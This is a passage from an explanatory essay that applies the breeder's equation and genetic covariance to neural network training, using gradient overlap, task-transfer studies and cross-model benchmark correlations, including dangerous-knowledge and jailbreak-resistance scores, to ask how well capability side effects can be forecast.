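Still, correlated responses are generally harder to forecast. They depend on two heritabilities and a genetic correlation, and the correlation is usually the least certain of the three. For days open in dairy cows, estimates of the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. With the other parameters unchanged, the highest estimate gives a predicted side effect nearly twice as large as the lowest. The covariance is also more likely to change during selection, so Bohren and colleagues concluded that predictions over many generations would need new parameter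 estimates in each generation.

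## One training step: what plays the part of genetic covariance in a neural network

The breeder's equation forecasts one generation at a time. The closest equivalent to a generation in neural network training is a single gradient step, which changes all the model's parameters (mostly weights) by small amounts. For a small enough step, a little algebra gives an equation of the same form as the breeder's equation, Δz = Gβ, where G is the table of genetic variances and covariances and β is the strength of selection on each trait.

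### From parameters to skills

Suppose we score a model on several skills. Let z be the list of scores and θ the list of the model's parameters. The gradient of a skill's score gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the score changes as that parameter increases. Stacking the gradients gives a matrix, J, with one row per skill and one column per parameter.

Training puts a weight on each skill, and β is the list of these weights. A developer who trains only on algebra gives algebra a weight of 1 and every other skill a weight of 0. One step of gradient ascent on the weighted total of the scores changes the parameters by

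Δθ = ηJᵀβ

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, so Jᵀβ is the sum of the skills' gradients, each multiplied by its weight. Developers usually minimise a loss, a measure of the model's errors, but the equation is the same if the score is the negative of the loss.

If the step is small, each score changes by the sum of its slopes times the changes in the parameters:

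Δz ≈ JΔθ = ηJJᵀβ

The matrix ηJJᵀ takes the place of G. Its entry for skills A and B is η times the inner product of their gradients, which multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the products. This inner product is the gradient overlap of the two skills. Training on either skill improves the other if the overlap is positive and harms it if the overlap is negative.

No published source appears to give this derivation with a model's skills as the traits, although each step is ordinary calculus. Researchers use the same kind of table, called the neural tangent kernel, but usually compute it for a model's outputs on individual examples. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, uses the same notation, in which J_oJ_uᵀ describes how training on example u affects the output for example o.

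| Breeding | One gradient step |
|---|---|
| Trait means | Skill scores, z |
| Genes | Parameters, θ |
| G matrix | ηJJᵀ |
| Selection gradient, β | Weight that training puts on each skill, β |
| Genetic correlation, r_A | Cosine of the angle between two gradients |

### A model with three parameters

Take an invented model with only three parameters and two skills. The gradient of A is (3, 1, 0) and the gradient of B is (1, 2, 2). The overlap of A with itself is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10, that of B with itself is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and that of A with B is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. With η = 0.1,

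ηJJᵀ = [[1.0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.9]]

A training step on A therefore adds 1.0 to A and 0.5 to B. A step on B adds 0.9 to B and 0.5 to A.

The matrix is symmetric, so the side effect is 0.5 in both directions. But the direct gains differ, so the side effect per point of direct gain does too. Training on A adds 0.50 points of B for each point of A gained, while training on B adds 0.56 points of A for each point of B gained.

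This difference can be much larger. If the gradient of B were half as long, (0.5, 1, 1), a step on B would add only 0.225 to B but 0.25 to A, so the side effect would exceed the intended gain. Measuring B in units twice as large would also halve its gradient. A comparison of spillover between two benchmarks therefore depends partly on the units in which each is scored.

The cosine of the angle between the gradients does not depend on the units. It equals the overlap divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths, here 5/√(10 × 9) = 0.53, just as a genetic correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. By the breeders' rule for selection experiments, which also applies here, the product of the two spillover ratios is the square of the cosine (0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28). A developer could therefore estimate the cosine from two short training runs without comparing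 the gradients directly.

Preventing the side effect reduces the gain in the target, as it did for the bird breeder. To train on A while holding B constant, the developer has to give B a weight of −5/9. The gain in A then falls from 1.0 to 0.72. This 28 percent loss again equals the square of the cosine.

The first two parameters are the counterpart of pleiotropic genes because they affect both skills, while the third affects only B. But sharing parameters does not guarantee a side effect. If the gradient of B were (1, −3, 2), the products would be 3, −3 and 0, which sum to zero, so a small step on A would leave B unchanged.

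### The published links between evolution and learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, sets out the broadest comparison between natural selection and the algorithms that train neural networks. It starts from the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is any value that differs between individuals, and w is an individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. The covariance term is the change due to individuals with some values leaving more offspring than others. The other term is the average change in the value between parents and offspring.

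Frank then regresses w on θ. With several values at once, this turns the covariance term into Mf, where f lists the regression slopes and M is the covariance matrix of the values. Mf has the same form as Gβ, the right-hand side of Lande's equation. With the remaining terms, the general law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The bias, b, includes momentum, the tendency of some training algorithms to keep moving parameters in their previous direction. The last term, ξ, is random noise.

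On this account, training algorithms differ largely in their choice of M. Plain gradient descent uses ηI, where I is the identity matrix, so every parameter has the same learning rate η. Newton's method uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which shortens the step in directions where the slope changes quickly. Adam, a common algorithm for training neural networks, scales each parameter's step separately and adds momentum.

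Frank's θ stands for traits in biology and for parameters in machine learning, so in machine learning the law describes changes in parameters rather than skills. Converting parameter changes into skill changes requires J again, and the counterpart of G becomes JMJᵀ. The side effects of training therefore depend on the algorithm as well as on the model and the data. If the algorithm in the example moves the first parameter only a tenth as far as plain gradient descent would, a training step on A adds 0.19 to A and 0.23 to B, instead of 1.0 and 0.5.

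*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) contains the closest biological counterpart to JJᵀ. It treats each trait as a linear function of the genes near the average genotype. The covariance matrix of the traits is then JcJᵀ, where J contains the slopes of the traits with respect to the genes and c is the covariance matrix of the genes. The paper also compares genes to a network's weights, but it compares traits to the activity of the network's neurons rather than its skills.

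Combining this formula with Frank's M = ηI shows that ηJJᵀ is, to first order, the covariance matrix of skills in a population of slightly altered copies of one model. Every parameter varies independently across the copies with a variance of η. In the example, A would have a variance of 1.0 across the copies and a covariance of 0.5 with B. A breeder who selected among these copies would get the same forecast as a developer who took one gradient step.

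In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent" but criticises Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative", because it classifies the parts of an algorithm without specifying which evolutionary process, if any, the algorithm simulates. Grimmer's own, narrower proofs show that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data, faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population once it includes the right amount of random noise. That amount depends on the mutation rate and on how the population's variance changes. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term.

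These results show that the two kinds of equation have the same structure, but they are not evidence that gradient-based forecasts will be accurate. Frank states that the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis.

### One model is not a breeding population

One objection to the comparison is that G describes differences among many animals, whereas a developer usually trains a single model, which has no relatives, variance or heritability.

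Frank answers that an update depends only on the regression slopes and matrices, whether they come from a population or from a calculation at one point. As the individuals in a population become more alike, the slopes approach ordinary gradients, and the matrix M still scales the step. This answers the objection for a single step, but some practical differences remain.

One difference favours the developer, who can calculate gradients directly from the model and a set of test questions. Breeders have to infer G from the resemblance between relatives, with large sampling errors. For a hundred skills, the developer needs only a hundred gradients to calculate all 5,050 distinct entries of the table. The estimates are still noisy because they depend on which questions the developer uses.

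Another difference is that selection can change a trait only if the animals in a herd differ in it, whereas gradient descent can change any parameter. Continued selection can also use up the differences between animals, as it partly did in the mice that researchers selected for running. Gradient descent does not use up variation, but the table still changes during training because the slopes depend on the current values of the parameters.

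Reproduction also differs, because a copied model inherits every parameter exactly, while a sexually produced offspring receives only half of each parent's genes. Grimmer's asexual population is a better match than a cattle herd because its offspring inherit combinations of genes almost intact, so the distinction between additive and total genetic variance disappears.

People also use breeding in online debates about AI risk to argue about what goals models will acquire. Some compare training to natural selection, which produced humans who use contraception, and conclude that models won't acquire the goals their developers intend. Others think selective breeding is a better comparison, because developers choose the training data and rewards much as breeders choose an animal's surroundings and parents. They point to dogs, most of which are friendly to people.

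Supporters of the breeding comparison acknowledge that it is imperfect. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear and then select whole animals, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight in response to each example. Some people therefore think learning in the human brain is a closer match.

That dispute is mostly about behaviour, especially motives. A forecast of side effects only needs the analogy to hold in two ways. Several skills must depend on the same parameters, and a table of slopes must capture how those skills change together. Experiments on networks can test both conditions directly. The friendliness of dogs is not evidence for them, nor do the differences between a genome and a network refute them.

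### Does gradient overlap predict transfer?

The most direct evidence concerns single examples. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the effect of one training step on example u on a model's prediction for another example, o:

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o,u) G(u)

Here π(o) is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers for o. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the gradient overlap between the two examples. A depends only on the model's current probabilities for o. G(u), which is unrelated to the breeder's G matrix, is the gap between the model's prediction for u and the target. If the model already answers u correctly, G(u) is close to zero, so even a large overlap has little effect.

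Ren and Sutherland illustrate the equation with a small network that learns to read handwritten digits. A training step on a 4 makes the network more confident about other 4s, but also slightly more likely to misread a similar-looking 9 as a 4. These effects build up over many steps, so the network gives images of 4s a higher probability of being 9s than of being most other digits. The same happens with 3 and 5, and with 5 and 8.

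For whole tasks, the best-known early test is that of Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*. They wanted to know which tasks to train together in one image-processing network. During training, they took a trial step on task i and checked the loss on task j before and after it. The affinity of i for j was

Z = 1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before the step)

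For a small step, this is approximately the gradient overlap multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the loss on j. They averaged Z over all of training, then grouped tasks with high affinities. On five indoor-scene tasks, such as estimating depth and detecting edges, networks trained on these groups had a 10.0 percent lower test loss than one network trained on all five.

Fifty and colleagues also tested whether affinity could pick the best training partner for each of nine attributes of faces. Across the attributes, the gain from the chosen partner correlated at 0.93 with the gain from the best possible partner. This figure overstates the method's accuracy because one attribute had a far larger gain than the others, 8.38 percent, and without it the correlation is 0.63. For another attribute, the method chose the worst available partner. The partners' affinities for that attribute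 were almost equal, so small errors could decide the choice.

Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, later measured how much each task gained when a network learned it together with another task instead of alone. They compared these gains with the affinities of Fifty and colleagues and with a newer score, which they calculated from gradient overlaps and averaged over training.

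| Data | Correlation with measured gain: 2021 affinity | Correlation with measured gain: newer score |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes of faces | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Temperature over time | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Classification of molecules | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Demand for public transport | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The nine facial attributes were the same ones Fifty and colleagues had used. Even the newer score accounts for only about 10 to 22 percent of the variation in gains (the squared correlations). It is somewhat informative about which pairs will help each other, but it predicts poorly how much they will help.

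According to Ayman and colleagues, gradient overlaps are on a different scale from final gains, and adding up pairwise overlaps leaves out interactions among three or more tasks. They therefore used the measured results of a few task groups to correct the gradient-based scores. With ten measured groups, the corrected forecasts had correlations of 0.45 to 0.84 with the gains in new groups. The averaged 2021 affinities had correlations of 0.05 to 0.47 on the same test. Gradients seem most useful when combined with some real measurements of transfer.

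In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most closely resembles how current language models are trained. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science. During training, they repeatedly estimated the cosines between the six domains' gradients. To save computation, they used only the gradients from the last four layers and compressed each one to 4,096 numbers.

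The cosines broadly matched the transfer that Yang and colleagues measured by training on one domain at a time. Gradients from the table problems aligned with those from simulation, science and logic, and training on tables gave some of the largest gains in other domains. Gradients from mathematics aligned weakly, and often negatively, with those from every other domain, and training on mathematics gave the smallest gains elsewhere, though these were still positive. It improved simulation by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for training on tables. The cosines were therefore better at ranking the domains than at predicting the size or even the sign of a side effect.

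Yang and colleagues then used the cosines to decide which domain to train on next, favouring domains whose gradients aligned with those of the others. The average score over all benchmarks was 33.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 31.3 percent for the larger one, compared with 32.1 and 28.5 percent when the choice depended only on how much the model could currently learn from each domain. The gradients therefore contained useful information about transfer.

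The same experiment produced gains that the gradients did not predict. The new schedule gave mathematics and programming less training than an even split would have, and their gradients had little or negative alignment with those of the other domains. The larger model still scored 46.9 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 41.9 percent under random sampling. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on the other domains strengthened a general ability to solve problems with checkable answers. The evidence for this is limited because the smaller model gained only half a point, well within the variation between runs.

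Other measures of similarity, such as comparing the text of the training data with that of the test, can mislead a forecaster. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), text similarity had a correlation of only 0.112 with the gains from fine-tuning, which was not statistically significant. Gradient scores did better in most of Ayman and colleagues' tests, though those used different models and tasks.

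Another approach is to count the internal components that two tasks share. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares the 400 most important components for each task in 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks. The more components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one harmed performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning reduced the harm, which suggests that changes to them caused some of it.

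This does not contradict the JJᵀ equation. A count of shared components has no sign, so it can indicate that two skills are likely to affect each other but not whether the effect will be good or bad. Gradient overlap has a sign, and for the same kind of training it can be positive for one skill and negative for another. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) examines training that makes a model represent different languages more similarly. The gradients of this training generally pointed in a similar direction to those for classifying sentences, but their alignment with the gradients for labelling each word's part of speech was often close to zero or negative.

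### Large steps and changing gradients

The equation Δz ≈ ηJJᵀβ treats every skill as a linear function of the parameters. According to *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024), the neural tangent kernel describes learning well where a linear function approximates the model well locally. When the parameters move farther, the slopes in J change, and the forecast can fail badly.

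The three-parameter model can illustrate this. Suppose that the slope of B with respect to the first parameter falls by one unit for every unit by which that parameter increases, while all the other slopes stay constant. Each step of training on A still adds 1.0 to A. The starting gradients predict that B will rise by 0.5 per step, but after n steps it has actually risen by

0.5n − 0.045n²

| Steps of training on A | Forecast change in B | Actual change in B |
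|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.375 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 6.00 | −0.48 |

The forecast is 10 percent too high after one step and ten times too high after ten, and it has the wrong sign after twelve. B starts to decline after about five and a half steps, when the overlap becomes negative. This resembles the simulated animals in which selection on X first raised Y and then lowered it. One step with a learning rate of 1.0 would take the model to the same place as ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1, but small steps let the developer recalculate the gradients along the way.

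How quickly the overlaps change in real models depends on the kind of training. According to Ren and Sutherland, the kernel usually changes slowly during fine-tuning with a small learning rate. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites their evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. A forecast for a short fine-tuning run with a small learning rate might therefore remain usable for many steps.

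Larger changes to a model are harder to forecast. Fifty and colleagues found that affinities changed throughout training without an obvious pattern. Task groups chosen using affinities from only the first quarter of training beat random groups by 3.67 percent, compared with 5.13 percent for groups chosen using the whole of training. Doubling the learning rate also changed which tasks were best to train together. The best groups at the higher rate were 1.2 to 3.2 percent less accurate than the best groups at the normal rate.

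Early measurements can be particularly uninformative. Fifty and colleagues found that all tasks had similar, positive affinities for one another in the first steps of training. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in RL, although their models had already been pretrained. All six domains appeared to transfer well for about the first 50 steps, and tables rose to the top while mathematics and programming fell to the bottom only between steps 50 and 100. A developer who measured the overlaps once, before the run, could have missed the differences that mattered later.

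### Loss is only a stand-in for skill

A benchmark usually marks each answer right or wrong. A very small change in the parameters normally doesn't change any of these marks, so the gradient of the score is zero almost everywhere and can't be used for forecasting. Researchers instead calculate gradients of a loss, such as one that rises as the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers. They can use gradient overlap to forecast the change in this loss, but must still work out what that change means for the benchmark score.

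The loss can even improve while the model becomes less likely to give the answer the developer wanted. In direct preference optimisation, a common method of fine-tuning, developers give the model pairs of responses and train it to favour the better one. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one, which can happen even when both become less likely. Ren and Sutherland explain that when training pushes down a response that is already improbable, most of the lost probability goes to whichever response was already most likely, which may be neither of the two.

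The example also shows that such a loss measures behaviour more directly than capability. Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests for malware may sharply raise its loss on examples of malware without removing its ability to write malware. To forecast a dangerous capability, a developer would need a loss that measures the best performance the model can produce.

The developer also needs examples of the skill, because without them there is no loss to differentiate and no row in J.

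## Benchmark scores across many models: do correlated scores predict side effects?

A forecaster who can't calculate a model's gradients can still measure how skills vary together by correlating benchmark scores across many finished models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of these correlations for more than a dozen benchmarks. They are rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the same models. The median is 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Models that are good at mathematics are therefore usually good at programming too.

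The table looks like the one breeders use, and it takes little effort to make. But each entry is an across-model correlation, which measures how two benchmark scores vary together across different models. A side effect is a change in one model after training, so the entries may or may not predict it.

### One component behind many scores

Researchers usually summarise such tables with principal component analysis. With two benchmarks, such as mathematics and programming, each model is a point whose coordinates are its two scores. If the scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. The procedure is the same with ten benchmarks, except that the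 cloud has ten dimensions.

Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. If the first share is large, a single number for each model reproduces most of the table. When K benchmarks have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation r, the first share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For 15 benchmarks with correlations of 0.73, this gives 75 percent. For two uncorrelated benchmarks it still gives 50 percent, so a large share means less when there are few benchmarks.

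In three studies of benchmark scores across many models, a single component or factor accounts for roughly 70 to 80 percent of the variance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together for about 97 percent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers newer models, reports a single factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance in ten benchmarks over 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent for the first factor, and up to three factors larger than random data would produce.

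Human test scores also tend to rise together, and psychologists call the common part the general factor, or g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real mental capacity or only a convenient summary of the scores, and researchers disagree about the same question for language models.

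### Forecasting with observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to the amount of computation its developer used for training. It works best within one family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, because some families gain more skill than others from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws get round this by using the components as a common scale. They have two parts:

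S ≈ a_f + b_f log C

score on a new task ≈ logistic(w·S + k)

S is the list of a model's positions on the first three components, C is its training computation, and a_f and b_f differ from family to family. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant k belong to the new task and are the same for all families. Within families, the first component followed the logarithm of computation closely, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for.)

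Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and forecasting the scores of stronger ones. One test used tasks on which other researchers had described emergent abilities, where scores stay near zero in weaker models and then rise steeply. They normally fitted the curves to 47 models and forecast the scores of the other 30. For two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves only to even weaker models and left a mathematics benchmark out of the components because it would have made the forecast too easy. The forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on training computation.

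The researchers also forecast how well models would perform as agents, which complete tasks in many steps. They fitted their curves without the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, GPT-4 on the other). The forecasts for those models were again accurate, even though the models used for fitting were much weaker. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024, and when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the curves for the emergent tasks still predicted performance well.

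This is good evidence that scores on some skills can forecast scores on others, even in models that did not exist when the forecast was made. The forecasts apply to the next, stronger model, provided developers keep improving models in roughly the same way. They do not show how training one model on one skill affects its other skills. For example, programming had a large weight in the forecasts for both agent benchmarks. Training on programming may well produce better agents, but the weights would look the same if the developers who trained hardest on code had also trained hardest on agent tasks.

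Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise this method for fitting a separate coefficient for every pair of model family and benchmark, which they say leads to weak predictions. They instead estimate a hidden skill profile for each family. On 12 benchmarks, patterns specific to skills and families described the scores better than a single aggregate scaling law.

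Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared forecasting methods using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted the lowest 80 percent of that task's scores and forecast the highest 20 percent. The average squared error was 3.56 for forecasts from model size alone, 1.47 for the approach of Ruan and colleagues, and 1.16 for Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences several hidden capabilities and each task also has measurement error. Both methods clearly beat size alone. Kearns's model did better than Ruan and colleagues' approach on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task accounts for about 70 percent of it.

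### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces a model to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula is

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The index gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Because the scale is shared, the index can compare two models that have never been run on the same benchmark. It now uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

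The index can forecast scores on any benchmark on the scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If a hypothetical hacking benchmark has a slope of 2 and the best model now scores 20 percent, a year of progress adds 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 to the number inside the logistic function. This raises the expected score to 43 percent, or to 38 and 49 percent at the ends of the confidence interval. This range covers only the uncertainty in the trend, not the possibility that hacking doesn't follow the index well.

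Most benchmarks follow the formula fairly well. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula fits the scores that Ho and colleagues used to estimate it, so it would probably be less accurate for a new benchmark.

The formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

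Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and estimates missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. The second, which is only borderline significant, has positive weights for operating a computer and playing a factory-building game, and negative weights for understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. One developer's priorities therefore seem to form a separate but weak dimension in the scores.

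### How the correlations change over time

Selection changed the G matrix itself in the running mice. Krakauer examines whether the table of model scores has also changed, using four benchmarks: a general knowledge exam, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of programming problems.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
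| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 64 percent as a sign that models have grown more specialised since developers introduced ones that reason at length before answering. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from so few models. Four models can produce at most three components, so even random scores would give the first one a large share of the variation. The newest models also score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, which leaves little variation apart from noise.

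The decline almost disappears when one analysis includes all the models. The first component's share stays above 90 percent throughout and ends at 93 percent. Late models score so much higher than early ones across the benchmarks that the gap hides any differences in recent models' relative strengths. Epoch AI similarly warns that the benchmarks in its own table will tend to correlate strongly when their scores cover many years of models.

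Release date only partly explains the general factor. Krakauer analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks and removed each benchmark's trend over time, so that a model's score measured how far it was above or below normal for its release date. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Among models of the same age, those unusually good at one benchmark still tend to be unusually good at the others.

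Krakauer also removed the general factor. The ten remaining correlations averaged -0.24, and seven of them were negative. Krakauer sees this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor, but arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly the same average. If five benchmarks have equal weights in the first component, the five remainders for each model add up to zero. If the remainders also have equal variances, their average correlation has to be -1/4. Krakauer's weights were nearly equal.

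The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still correlated positively (0.59), as did school mathematics and programming (0.53), but school mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at -0.80. Some of these correlations were unstable. When Krakauer analysed the periods separately, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 among the models of 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among those of mid-2024. A forecast based on the first figure would have been wrong within months, although each figure comes from fewer than ten models.

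### Why this is not a genetic correlation

Two scores can rise together across models for at least three reasons. The higher-scoring models may be larger, and larger models generally do better across tasks. Developers may have trained for both skills. Or training on one skill may improve the other. The correlation predicts a side effect only in the last case.

An invented example shows how hard it is to tell from the correlation which case applies. Suppose a model's algebra score is the sum of a general part, which depends on the model's size, and a separate part, which depends on algebra training. Its chemistry score is the sum of the same general part and a separate part that depends on chemistry training. Across models, the general part has a variance of 3, each separate part has a variance of 1, and all three are independent. Each score then has a variance of 4 and their covariance is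 3, so the correlation is 0.75.

Algebra training that adds 10 points in algebra adds nothing in chemistry. Building a larger model whose general part is 10 points higher adds 10 points in both. A forecaster who treats the correlation between the two scores as a genetic correlation will wrongly expect the algebra training to add 7.5 points in chemistry.

Suppose instead that chemistry problems require algebra, and that a chemistry score is three quarters of the algebra score plus an independent part with a variance of 1.75. Both variances are still 4 and the correlation is still 0.75, but the algebra training now adds 7.5 points in chemistry. Training on chemical facts, however, adds nothing to algebra. The two situations produce the same table of correlations but different side effects.

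Breeders face the same problem with phenotypic correlations. Better-fed animals in a flock can do better on several traits at once, just as larger models from developers with bigger budgets can score higher on several benchmarks. Neither size nor budget is randomly assigned across models.

When Kearns adjusted statistically for model size, the average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance, while in the structured capabilities model, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent. But a version that used the same logistic scale for the scores and left size out gave nearly the same split, 41 and 37 percent, so the change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up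 the dominant factor. The remaining correlation of 0.48 also doesn't prove that improving one skill improves others, because a developer who trains carefully for one task probably does so for the rest.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring side effects. They analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and separated each model's results into a general factor and a factor specific to each of six benchmarks. They estimated how these factors varied with model size and type of training, allowing for differences between the people and organisations that submitted the models.

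A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 1.05-unit increase in the general factor. The only specific factor that also rose substantially was the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, which increased by 0.52. Larger models thus appear to gain knowledge beyond their general improvement, but little extra skill in following instructions or reasoning.

Training models to follow instructions was associated with a gain of 1.82 units in the factor specific to instruction-following and a loss of 1.03 units in the factor specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over long stories. The loss looks like a harmful side effect that a table of positive correlations would not have suggested. Hardy and colleagues call this pattern a possible trade-off. On their measure of reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, the gain scored 0.99 and the loss only 0.47. The comparison is also between different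 models, which may differ in ways besides instruction training. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to compare copies of the same model trained with and without instruction data.

### Biology, chemistry and hacking scores

Some of the clearest evidence on dangerous knowledge comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They calculated the first component of 12 ordinary benchmarks for 26 chat models and compared it with scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They reversed the proxy scores so that higher meant safer, but in the table higher means more dangerous knowledge.

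| Subject of the questions | Rank correlation with general component | Rank correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Hacking | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are almost as high as the median correlation of 0.90 between the Epoch Capabilities Index and its component benchmarks. Dangerous knowledge, as this test measures it, therefore rose with general ability much as other knowledge did. This fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that larger models gain extra knowledge. A developer planning a larger general model in 2024 could have predicted with some confidence that it would do better on all three subjects.

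Squaring the correlations shows that the general component accounts for 66 to 77 percent of the variation in the models' ranks, leaving 23 to 34 percent that a general index doesn't capture. If rank correlations behave like ordinary ones, a forecast based on a correlation of 0.86 has about half the typical error of a forecast made with no information about the model.

The forecast is less useful for comparing frontier models with each other. Ren and colleagues' collection ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time. Suppose a regulator compares only leading models, and their general ability varies a third as much as in the full collection. If everything else stays the same, a correlation of 0.86 falls to 0.49, and the general component then accounts for only 24 percent of the variation in hacking knowledge.

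Exam questions are also an imperfect measure of what a model could help someone do. *FUSE* (2026) tests models on chemical and biological hazards and scores a subset of 138 "enabling" questions separately. Accuracy on this subset was up to 16.8 percentage points lower than on the full set. The paper concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates a model's operational knowledge of hazards unless testers separate the questions by how specific they are. A forecast based on a general science score could therefore overestimate the operational knowledge that matters most.

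For hacking, the error may go in the other direction. Breaking into a computer is a long task that combines programming with many separate actions, and Claude models do better at similar work than their general scores predict. A general index would then underestimate the hacking ability of a model whose developer had concentrated on this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* judges the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with an index built for the purpose from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, rather than with Epoch AI's general index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw.

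General ability predicts behaviour much less well. Ren and colleagues also measured how often models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations of -0.28 to -0.43 with the general component. More capable models scored higher on weapons knowledge and were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, but the correlation with jailbreak resistance was too weak to predict how any particular model would behave.

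### Deep or contingent?

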